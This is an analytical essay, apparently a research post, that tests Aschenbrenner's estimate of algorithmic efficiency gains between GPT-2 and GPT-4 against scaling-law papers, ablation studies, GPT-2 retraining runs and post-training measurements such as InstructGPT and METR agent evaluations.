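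Situational Awareness also makes a rough check using prices. At launch, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, about the same as GPT-3's $60. Under the scaling laws of 2022, a developer with 100 times the effective compute should use about ten times the parameters, and the cost of running a model rises roughly with its parameters. Aschenbrenner inferred that better methods had cancelled the expected price rise and supplied about half of the growth in effective compute, counted in OOMs. On that reasoning, the efficiency gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would equal the physical gain of about 67x, or 1.8 OOMs, which is near the top of his range even for the short window. But prices also depend on the cost of chips, which had fallen, and on the profit margins OpenAI chose. Aschenbrenner called the calculation naive, and it can't determine the length of the window.

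### A rate that includes the arrival of the transformer

Ho's trend covers 2012 to 2023. In 2017, researchers introduced the transformer, which replaced recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. All the GPT models are transformers, so the switch contributed to the trend's average rate but not to the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about 22,000x from 2014 to 2023, or 3.0x a year, which compounds to 85x over four years. They estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. Excluding the transformer leaves a gain of about 3,100x, or 2.4x a year and 35x over four years. If the transformer's factor was 46, the remaining gain is 2x a year and 16x over four years.

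The team also tested whether the pace changed by fitting separate rates before and after a cutoff year, for each cutoff from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was faster after every cutoff, by a large margin for 2017 and slightly for the others. This is only weak evidence against a slowdown after the transformer arrived, because the team warns that it had too little data to detect a modest change in either direction.

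A second result in the same paper seems to support Aschenbrenner's view of GPT-3, but it can't show that methods improved more slowly than usual. Ho and colleagues divided the improvement between pairs of models into the part due to scale and the part due to better methods. Better methods account for about 5% of the improvement between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-2, 7% up to GPT-3, and 13% up to Gopher, a large DeepMind model of 2021. These shares come from the fitted formula, which assumes that methods improve at a constant yearly rate, and they are small because compute grew so quickly in those years.

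The formula also treats all models published on the same date as equally well made. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, calls this assumption clearly false, since some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit could attribute the effect of one to the other. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the resulting error could go either way and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The same article gives a wider interval of 1.5x to 64x a year for Ho's estimate, recalculated on updated data. Over four years, the top of that interval implies an implausible gain of 17 million times, so the upper limit reflects noise in the data more than GPT-4's actual efficiency.

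The rate may also understate OpenAI's own efficiency gains, because it comes from a trend fitted to published models, and the leading laboratories had stopped publishing many of their methods by 2022.

### Gains at one level and at another

Aschenbrenner's sum requires the multiplier at GPT-4's level of performance, which is how much more compute GPT-2's methods would have needed to reach that level. The multiplier at GPT-2's level is easier to observe, because researchers can find later models that match GPT-2 with less compute. The two are equal only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho's formula assumes that it does, so it gives one halving time for all levels of performance.

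As a check, Ho and colleagues also measured the fall in compute at three fixed levels between 2019 and 2023.

| Performance level | Halving time | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia, 2019) | 14.9 months | about 9x |
| GPT-2 | 5.9 months | about 280x |
| Gopher | 6.9 months | about 120x |

The levels Ho and colleagues used for GPT-2 and Megatron-LM overlap, yet two measurements at nearly the same performance differ by a factor of 30. Most of the spread therefore probably comes from having only a handful of models at each level, and it doesn't prove that gains vary by level. Ho and colleagues preferred the statistical fit for this reason.

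The fit is also based mostly on models that used far less compute than GPT-4. About 80% of the models whose compute is known used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. GPT-2 falls inside that range, but GPT-4 used about 2,000 times the upper limit. According to the paper, no gain in its data reached even 10,000x, so the 22,000x total is an extrapolation.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by training transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of the compute budget of a notable model in 2023, the gap between the LSTM and an early transformer grows to 352 times. By contrast, a transformer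 with the main post-2017 design changes improved with scale at almost the same rate as one without them, so those changes reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year. Ho's trend gives 22,000x, or 2.8x a year. Dividing 3,360 by the 352 that came from adopting the transformer leaves about 10x for everything later, or 1 OOM, which is the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range. This estimate leaves out improvements in training text and in how programs split text into tokens, so the true gain could be several times larger. It also rests on experiments that, as Epoch AI notes, went no higher than 10^18 FLOP.

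A yearly rate also depends on the method used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same modern design. The efficiency multiplier of these transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale, but their multiplier over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, because only their size changes. GPT-2 is an ordinary transformer, so a rate that comes largely from the LSTM's weakness at scale overstates the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

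Epoch AI made a comparison at GPT-3's level of compute that doesn't involve LSTMs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute the same improvement would have taken, which implied that algorithmic efficiency improved 2x to 5x a year. This is close to Ho's rate, though the period includes three years of progress after GPT-4's training ended.

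### The estimates of December 2025

Two estimates from December 2025 are much faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a later paper with the same first author, Anson Ho, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but shared the same methods, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

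Because k is a small number in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated rate. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20x. The full range was 1x to 50x. Following the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones gave a central rate of 9x. Like the 2024 paper, this one assumes the same rate at every scale. It notes that the true rate might differ between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, roughly the range from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but that there was not enough data to check.

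The second estimate, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls once one developer has reached it. It uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate of decline was 16x a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Taking other evidence into account, he expected 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

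Individual capability levels gave rates from 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using far more compute than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it about a week later. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently, had caused the high rates. The author removed both, and the weighted average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted the correction but still preferred the median. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried a similar method in an appendix and got a median of about 10x, with a range of 2x to 400x. They judged it less reliable than their main method.

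Matching an existing level of capability is easier than surpassing it, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. This technique, called distillation, reduces the compute needed to match that level. Epoch AI notes that it does not help a developer reach a higher level with the same compute, so effective compute is a misleading measure for distilled models. MIRI's estimate includes distilled models, but Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to leave them out. OpenAI presumably had no stronger model to distill from when it trained GPT-4.

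The catch-up estimate also contains no data from before GPT-4. Its record begins with GPT-4 on 14 or 15 March 2023, and GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass the four lowest score levels only because weaker models are missing. The estimate can show how quickly the compute needed to match GPT-4's performance fell after its release. At the score level just below GPT-4's, it fell by 8.6x a year until July 2025. Applying the median rate of 16x a year to the two years before GPT-4 would give an efficiency gain of 256x. Applying it to the four years before GPT-4 would give 65,000x, more than ten times the growth in physical compute. No evidence from those years supports a gain of that size.

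The *Rosetta Stone* rate is a better candidate for 2019 to 2022, since it is meant to track the quality of methods at the frontier. A rate of 6x a year gives 36x (1.6 OOMs) over two years, which is within Aschenbrenner's range, and 1,300x (3.1 OOMs) over four years, which is well above it. But Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capability at the frontier grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. If better methods caused some of that speed-up, a rate that includes the later years is too high for the earlier ones.

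Both December estimates also use benchmark scores of finished models, so they include some of the gains from post-training. Ho's 2024 estimate uses next-token prediction and leaves out most of those gains. Aschenbrenner counts post-training under "unhobbling", separately from effective compute, so putting 6x or 16x a year into his sum would count some of those gains twice.

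## Estimating algorithmic efficiency from individual improvements

The yearly rates come from trends across hundreds of models, few of them OpenAI's. We can also estimate the efficiency term by listing the improvements known when OpenAI trained GPT-4, measuring how much compute each one saves, and combining the savings. Anyone can check each improvement by experiment. But OpenAI has never said which improvements went into GPT-4, so outsiders have to list those that were public by mid-2022 and assume that OpenAI used them or had something as good.

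In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner lists efficiency gains from a few individual improvements. He attributes a gain of 3x or more to a new rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text, and a gain he doesn't quantify to mixture-of-experts designs. He also cites a paper that implies a gain of about 6x from smaller changes to architecture and training.

### The Chinchilla rule

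Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. GPT-3 fits that advice, with over a hundred times GPT-2's parameters but no more training tokens.

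Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that a model's parameter count and training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of MMLU questions correctly, against Gopher's 60.0%.

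DeepMind's team traced the inaccuracy of Kaplan's earlier rule partly to its training schedule. An optimizer takes smaller steps towards the end of a run, which lowers the model's error. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every model and measured short runs partway through it, which made those runs look worse than they needed to be. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's, and many had fewer than 100 million parameters.

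*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the new rule as about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training compute is 120 × parameters squared, so GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP should have been used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
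| GPT-3's compute at 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| GPT-4, from the leaked figures | about 270 billion active | 13 trillion | 48 |

To keep all 175 billion parameters, OpenAI would have needed about 4 trillion tokens and 12 to 14 times as much compute.

The saving can be calculated from the error formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. The formula has a term that shrinks as the model grows, a term that shrinks as the amount of training text grows, and a constant that no model can remove. For GPT-3 the size term is about 0.06 and the text term about 0.25, so about four-fifths of the removable error came from too little text. By the same formula, a model with a good balance of size and text could have matched GPT-3 with about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used. This agrees with the 3x that Aschenbrenner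 gives for GPT-3's scale.

He adds that the gain grows with scale. Scaling GPT-3 up to GPT-4's compute by the 2020 rule would have produced a model with about 3.8 trillion parameters, trained on 0.9 trillion tokens. The formula implies that this model would have needed about 12 times as much compute as a balanced one, but this is a long extrapolation because GPT-4 used some 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

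GPT-2 did not have this imbalance, which began with GPT-3. It processed perhaps 290 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and the formula puts its waste at only about 1.2x, though it treats repeated tokens as new. How much the Chinchilla rule adds to the jump from GPT-2 therefore depends on how a developer would have scaled GPT-2 up in 2019. It adds about 12x if they would have followed Kaplan's advice, and almost nothing if they would have found the right balance anyway.

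### Architecture, mixture-of-experts and training text

The 6x figure comes from comparing a GPT-3-style transformer with an updated version called "Transformer++". Transformer++ uses a simpler way of rescaling the numbers that pass between layers (RMSNorm), a different way of marking each token's position, and another nonlinear function inside each layer (SwiGLU). It is also trained with a revised optimizer (AdamW). Aschenbrenner notes that the gain applies "at least at small scale".

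Gundlach and colleagues tested these parts one at a time. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

| Change | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Rescaling before each step in a layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Optimizer: SGD to AdamW | 1.67x |
| Position marking: sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44x |
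| SwiGLU instead of the older GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of the older LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Adam to AdamW; learning-rate schedules | under 1.05x |

The two largest gains don't count toward the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 because they came earlier. GPT-2 already used pre-layer normalization, and transformers of its day already used Adam, which performed about as well as AdamW in these tests. The next three gains together give only a 1.8x improvement. Estimates for individual improvements also vary, with earlier studies of rotary position embeddings finding gains from 1.1x to 1.7x.

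A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them, so it can hold many more parameters without doing more computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues didn't train one, because the design is hard to get working at small scale, but they reviewed other people's experiments and estimated that it saves at most 2x in compute. One of those studies found that a mixture-of-experts model needed roughly twice the compute to approach an ordinary model's performance. Hoffmann and colleagues mention earlier work in which the benefit shrank as models grew, although that work used a fixed amount of training text, which may have hidden some of the gain. Aschenbrenner's main example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out after GPT-4, and OpenAI has never confirmed that GPT-4 has this design.

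Better training text may have mattered more than any of these changes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article by Patel and Han, took one published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 recipe needed 3.7 times less compute than GPT-2's to reach the same score on ten easy benchmarks, while the 2025 text reduced compute 12x relative to a copy of GPT-2's dataset. This supports Epoch AI's suspicion that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. But the 12x includes three years of progress after GPT-4, and a study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that most older web datasets were within about 3x of one another.

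### Combining the multipliers

The simplest way to combine these figures is to multiply them. The low column below shows the smallest defensible value for each item, and the high column shows the largest.

| Improvement | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule, for a model scaled up from GPT-3 | 3x | 12x |
| Architecture and optimizer | 1.3x | 6x |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1x | 2x |
| Training text | 1x | 3x |
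| Product | 4x (0.6 OOMs) | about 430x (2.6 OOMs) |

Aschenbrenner's estimate of 1 to 2 OOMs is well within this range, but so are many other estimates. The product of the high estimates is almost certainly too high, because savings measured separately overlap.

The 1.3x in the low column is an example. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four of the modern parts at once, their individual results predicted a combined saving of 3.55x, but the measured saving was 1.33x, or 2.7x when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Across everything they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM networks to transformers, the predicted saving was 21.7x and the measured saving was 7.9x. The Dwarkesh Podcast figures have the same discrepancy. The gains of 3.7x and 12x multiply to 44x, but the team's joint measurement of 1.57x a year for six years comes to 15x. Patel and Han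 nonetheless judged the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the overlap to how the parts of a design fit together. When one part of a modern transformer is swapped for its older version, the other parts are still ones chosen to work with the newer version, so the model does worse than a consistently older design would. The experiment counts the loss from this mismatch as part of the newer part's gain, then does the same for the next part. In all three comparisons with fitted or joint measurements, multiplying the individual gains overstated the total gain by a factor of nearly three.

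Researchers also measured these improvements differently, some by prediction error and others by benchmark scores, at compute levels thousands of times apart. Multiplying the savings together may therefore not be valid, even when they don't overlap.

Using this method, Gundlach and colleagues could reproduce only a small part of the 22,000x gain that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Their small-scale experiments gave 7.9x, and other people's estimates for mixture-of-experts, text and token-splitting raised it to about 76x. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gave 3,360x, with two changes making up 88% of the gain in orders of magnitude. The larger was the switch to transformers, which predates GPT-2. The other was the Chinchilla rule, which gave 3.7x at that scale. Everything else came to 2.6x, mostly from the 2x estimate they took from others for mixture-of-experts.

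The extrapolated total is sensitive to the gap between the two architectures' rates of improvement. Changing that gap by 25% in either direction gave totals from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves fixed to match a measured error.

### The price argument

Aschenbrenner also used prices to estimate the combined gain without listing individual improvements. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters grow by half as many orders of magnitude as effective compute, and the price per token should rise with them. GPT-4 launched at about GPT-3's price, so he inferred that better methods had offset the expected rise and contributed as much as the 67x increase in physical compute, for a total increase in effective compute of roughly 4,500x.

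He names two ways this estimate could be wrong. A developer may find ways to run a model more cheaply that don't make training more efficient, which would make the estimate too high. Or a better training method may save compute without reducing the number of parameters, in which case the price would not reflect the saving.

A more serious problem is that the argument treats GPT-3 as correctly balanced, when it had more than three times as many parameters as it should have had. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have about 420 billion parameters. That is only 2.4 times GPT-3's size, and the leaked figures imply 1.5 times. The price rise to be explained is therefore about twofold, which cheaper chips alone could have offset. Most of the gain in Aschenbrenner's calculation comes from correcting GPT-3's proportions, which he already lists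 as the Chinchilla gain.

He supports the argument with later price cuts. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, cost 57 to 85 times less than GPT-4 had at launch. But these cuts came after GPT-4 was trained, and they concern the cost of running models, not training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, which wouldn't have helped OpenAI build GPT-4.

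### Retraining GPT-2

Because GPT-2's weights are public, anyone can train a new model and check whether it does as well. Andrej Karpathy has done this repeatedly. In 2024 he retrained the full 1.5-billion-parameter model with llm.c, his compact training program, on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives the rental price as $28 an hour, compared with $256 an hour for the original hardware.

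His later project, nanochat, dropped GPT-2's design and aimed only to match its ability. Willison (2025) reported that about 12 hours on a similar machine produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. By January 2026, the time had fallen to 3.04 hours in the $73 run that beat GPT-2 on 22 benchmarks.

| Run | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 boards | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
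| llm.c, 2024 | 8 H100 chips | 24 hours | $672 |
| nanochat, October 2025 | 8 H100 chips | about 12 hours | about $290 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 3.04 hours | about $73 |

The cost fell by a factor of about 590 from the first row to the last. Comparing the FLOP used in each run shows how much of this came from chips and how much from methods. A copy of the project's documentation on Mintlify lists 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP for the January run. GPT-2's original run took about 4 × 10^21, so better methods, including better training text, cut the compute by about 92x. The remaining 6.4x (590 / 92) came from cheaper computation.

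Chip prices are consistent with this. An H100 costs about $3 an hour and has a peak of roughly 990 trillion FLOP per second, which makes each FLOP about 6.3 times cheaper than on OpenAI's TPU boards. If GPT-2's compute was at the low end of the hardware estimate, 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, methods account for 55x and chips for nearly 11x.

A 92x gain over seven years is about 1.9x a year. At a steady pace, the gain would have reached roughly 10x (1 OOM) by August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. That matches the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on a statistical model or on adding up separate improvements.

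This comparison probably overstates the gains from the new methods, though. GPT-2 seems to have gone over the same 40 gigabytes of text dozens of times, and a developer with plenty of fresh text can save a lot of compute by not repeating it. Modern collections also favor explanatory writing that helps on multiple-choice tests more than GPT-2's training text did. On the other hand, nanochat has kept improving, and RepoPilot lists a time of 1.65 hours in March 2026, after a change of training text and some automated tuning.

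In modded-nanogpt, an open contest started by the programmer Keller Jordan, the hardware stays the same. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small GPT-2-like model to an error of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text as fast as possible (SourcePulse, *modded-nanogpt by KellerJordan*). The baseline took 45 minutes. In June 2026, Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) reported a record of 77 seconds, which is 35 times faster.

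METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, broke down an earlier total of 31x by the source of the ideas. Ideas that contestants took from existing research contributed 6.7x, ideas they adapted contributed 3.0x, and ideas they invented contributed 1.6x.

A faster run doesn't always mean less computation, since contestants can also make the same operations run faster. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* describes a rough check that used AI coding tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record. The estimates fell about as quickly as the times. In one three-month stretch, engineering accounted for more of the speedup. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* credits about 19 seconds of the improvement to changes in the model and its training and 9 seconds to engineering, such as a faster program for computing attention.

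Most of this progress came after GPT-4, so the contest is not evidence of what OpenAI knew in 2022. It shows that optimizing for a small, fixed target can produce very large efficiency multipliers in a short time.

### From GPT-2's scale to GPT-4's

Aschenbrenner's sum depends on the compute saved at GPT-4's level of performance, but the contest's record run used at most 6 × 10^17 FLOP, about 30 million times less than GPT-4. Some gains shrink as training compute increases, while others grow.

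The gain from better text is the most likely to shrink at larger scale. Patel and Han argue that a small model benefits greatly from careful filtering because it has little capacity, while a large one can train on poorer text and still learn the useful parts. A developer training on 13 trillion tokens also can't be as selective as one training on 10 billion, because strict filtering would leave too little text and the model would have to repeat it many times. In their experiments, the Pile, a large and varied collection that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse than the copy of GPT-2's much smaller dataset. They expected the order to reverse at larger scale.

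The saving from the Chinchilla rule instead grows with model size, from 3x at GPT-3's scale to perhaps 12x at GPT-4's. Other improvements save little compute in small tests because their purpose is to keep large runs from failing. As models and clusters grow, the optimizer's updates to the parameters can suddenly become enormous and ruin the run, and several of these improvements make that less likely. Patel and Han had this problem even with their tiny models, when their version of GPT-3's recipe became unstable on the Pile. If GPT-2's methods could not have completed a run of GPT-4's size, the gain could not be expressed as a multiplier.

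GPT-3 was trained with nearly the same methods as GPT-2, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so someone could measure how much compute later methods save at that scale by training newer models to match its performance. Even a run as large as GPT-3's would cost only about $530,000 at nanochat's cost per FLOP. The same comparison can't be made for GPT-4, because nobody has trained a model with GPT-2's methods that performs as well.

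## Counting fine-tuning, prompting and tools as compute

Algorithmic efficiency covers improvements to pretraining, but OpenAI released GPT-2 as a base model and GPT-4 as an assistant that had also gone through RLHF. People had also learned to prompt models better. Few-shot prompting caught on with GPT-3 in 2020, and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, followed in 2022. Part of the gap users saw between the two models therefore came from improvements made after pretraining, which Aschenbrenner's 4.5 to 6 OOMs exclude.

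### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such techniques by how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect. They took the scores of a plain model trained with compute C and of the same model with the technique added, then estimated C′, the compute a plain model would need to reach the higher score.

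Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Suppose a model trained with 10^23 FLOP answers 40% of the questions on a test correctly, and 50% with a better prompt. If a model using the original prompt would need 5 × 10^23 FLOP to reach 50%, the better prompt is equivalent to 5x as much training compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), on that test.

This is the same kind of ratio as the efficiency multiplier, but it applies more narrowly. A better pretraining method usually helps on most tasks, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues warn that a 5x gain on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute.

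One study used published results, rather than new experiments, to estimate the gain from techniques such as fine-tuning, prompting and tool use. For each technique, it looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's as a lower bound on the gain.

Few-shot prompting is simple to convert to compute because OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, which makes training compute proportional to the number of parameters. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter version with worked examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion version without them, a gain equivalent to at least 26x more training compute (175 ÷ 6.7). On two other tests, the 13-billion version was the largest that the same small model with examples beat, so the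 gain was about 2x.

The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting comes from Google's PaLM models, which were all trained on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their parameter count. With this prompting, the 62-billion-parameter model matched the 540-billion one without it on two sets of math word problems, a gain equivalent to about 9x the training compute. On a puzzle about joining letters from different words, the 8-billion model with the prompting beat the 540-billion one without it, a gain of more than 67x.

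These figures are probably too high. The largest PaLM had only 1.4 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule, so it was weak for its compute and easy to beat. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a later family of models that were probably better balanced, and the gain was between 1.2x and 2x on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a math test, the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, so the method gave no meaningful estimate. These tests also involved less math than the earlier ones. The same correction applies to few-shot prompting. A balanced model could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of its compute, which would cut the 26x to roughly 9x.

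| Technique | Largest gain | Smallest gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | over 26x (SuperGLUE) | about 2x | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 67x (letter puzzle) | 1.2x (MMLU) | up to 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20x (facts, math, dates) | none (translation) | unchanged |
| Instruction training and RLHF (InstructGPT) | over 3,900x (raters' preference) | none (many language tests) | unchanged |

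Davidson's team concluded that most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5x, and some above 20x. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives this as 5x to 30x "on many benchmarks", or 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Each gain is for a technique on a test where it works, often one its inventors chose.

### The InstructGPT comparison

The largest gain in the table comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by applying RLHF to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts and trained the models to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings.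 Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language models to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. For the largest model, all this took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

To test the result, the contractors compared responses to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a base model about 135 times larger, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's response 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt.

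The small InstructGPT is a good stand-in for a post-trained GPT-2. It has 1.3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and its pretraining took about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, compared with an estimated 4 × 10^21 for GPT-2. If raters preferred it to GPT-3, they might well have preferred a GPT-2 with the same post-training.

That would not have made GPT-2 as capable as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also tested their models on standard language benchmarks, without examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks below.

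| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
| DROP (passage questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| French-to-English translation | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 |

Post-training did not improve the small model's score on HellaSwag and lowered its scores on the other three tests. All of these scores were far below the large base model's.

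The raters could still prefer the small model because they were judging responses to customers' requests, about 57% of which were open-ended writing and brainstorming and only about 18% classification and question answering. A base model often fails open-ended requests because it doesn't attempt them. When the team asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more story prompts. A small model that tries to write the story will usually beat a large one that doesn't, even if the large one knows more.

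The reinforcement learning had also optimized for exactly what the raters preferred. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had learned more than the tastes of 40 people. But the result still only shows which response people like better.

Davidson and colleagues got their figure of 3,900x by multiplying a gain of more than 30x from imitating the contractors by a gain of more than 130x from RLHF. They called the figure overly optimistic for the same reason. Their gains of more than 130x on a test of truthfulness and on summarization have a different flaw. The plain GPT-3 models scored 0.182 on summarization at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.197 at 6 billion and 0.196 at 175 billion. Because more pretraining hardly helps, even a small improvement from another source looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute.

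### One base model, several versions of GPT-4

METR (2024) measured the effect of post-training on GPT-4 by comparing several versions built on the same base model, so any difference between them came from work done after pretraining. METR ran each version as an agent, with a program that let the model repeatedly choose an action, such as running a command on a computer, and see the result. The 195 tasks included fixing broken servers, building simple websites, answering research questions with a web browser and making rough numerical estimates.

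| Version of GPT-4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Base model, with an example of agent behavior in the prompt | 5% (±2) |
| March 2023 release | about 20% |
| June 2023 update | 30% (±6) |
| June 2023 update with more tools and better scaffolding | 38% (±6) |

The 20% is from Situational Awareness, and the other figures are from METR. In the last row, the agent had tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. At each step the model proposed eight actions, and a reward model trained on human ratings picked one. Situational Awareness rounds the result to "nearly 40%".

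Most of the improvement came from OpenAI's post-training. The 8-percentage-point gain from METR's tools and scaffolding was not statistically significant. Two popular agent programs of the time did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so extra software can also reduce performance.

OpenAI's post-training added about as many percentage points as METR's best agent gained from running on GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Davidson and colleagues assume, from rough public estimates, that GPT-4 took about ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5. On that assumption, post-training was worth something like a 10x increase in training compute, or 1 OOM, on these tasks. The conversion is loose because the two models may differ in more than scale.

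The base model's 5% is probably too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompting it, and thinks more effort would have narrowed the gap. METR also chose tasks it expected to separate agents of about GPT-4's ability, and kept some task groups only if an agent built on the later GPT-4 Turbo could do at least one task in the group. These choices would tend to exaggerate the differences. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's paid service, and full access to the weights might have allowed larger gains.

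Only the gain from 5% to about 20% belongs to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as OpenAI released it, since the rest came later. Even that gain depends on the task, because RLHF did not raise GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions.

### Whether the gains belong in the total

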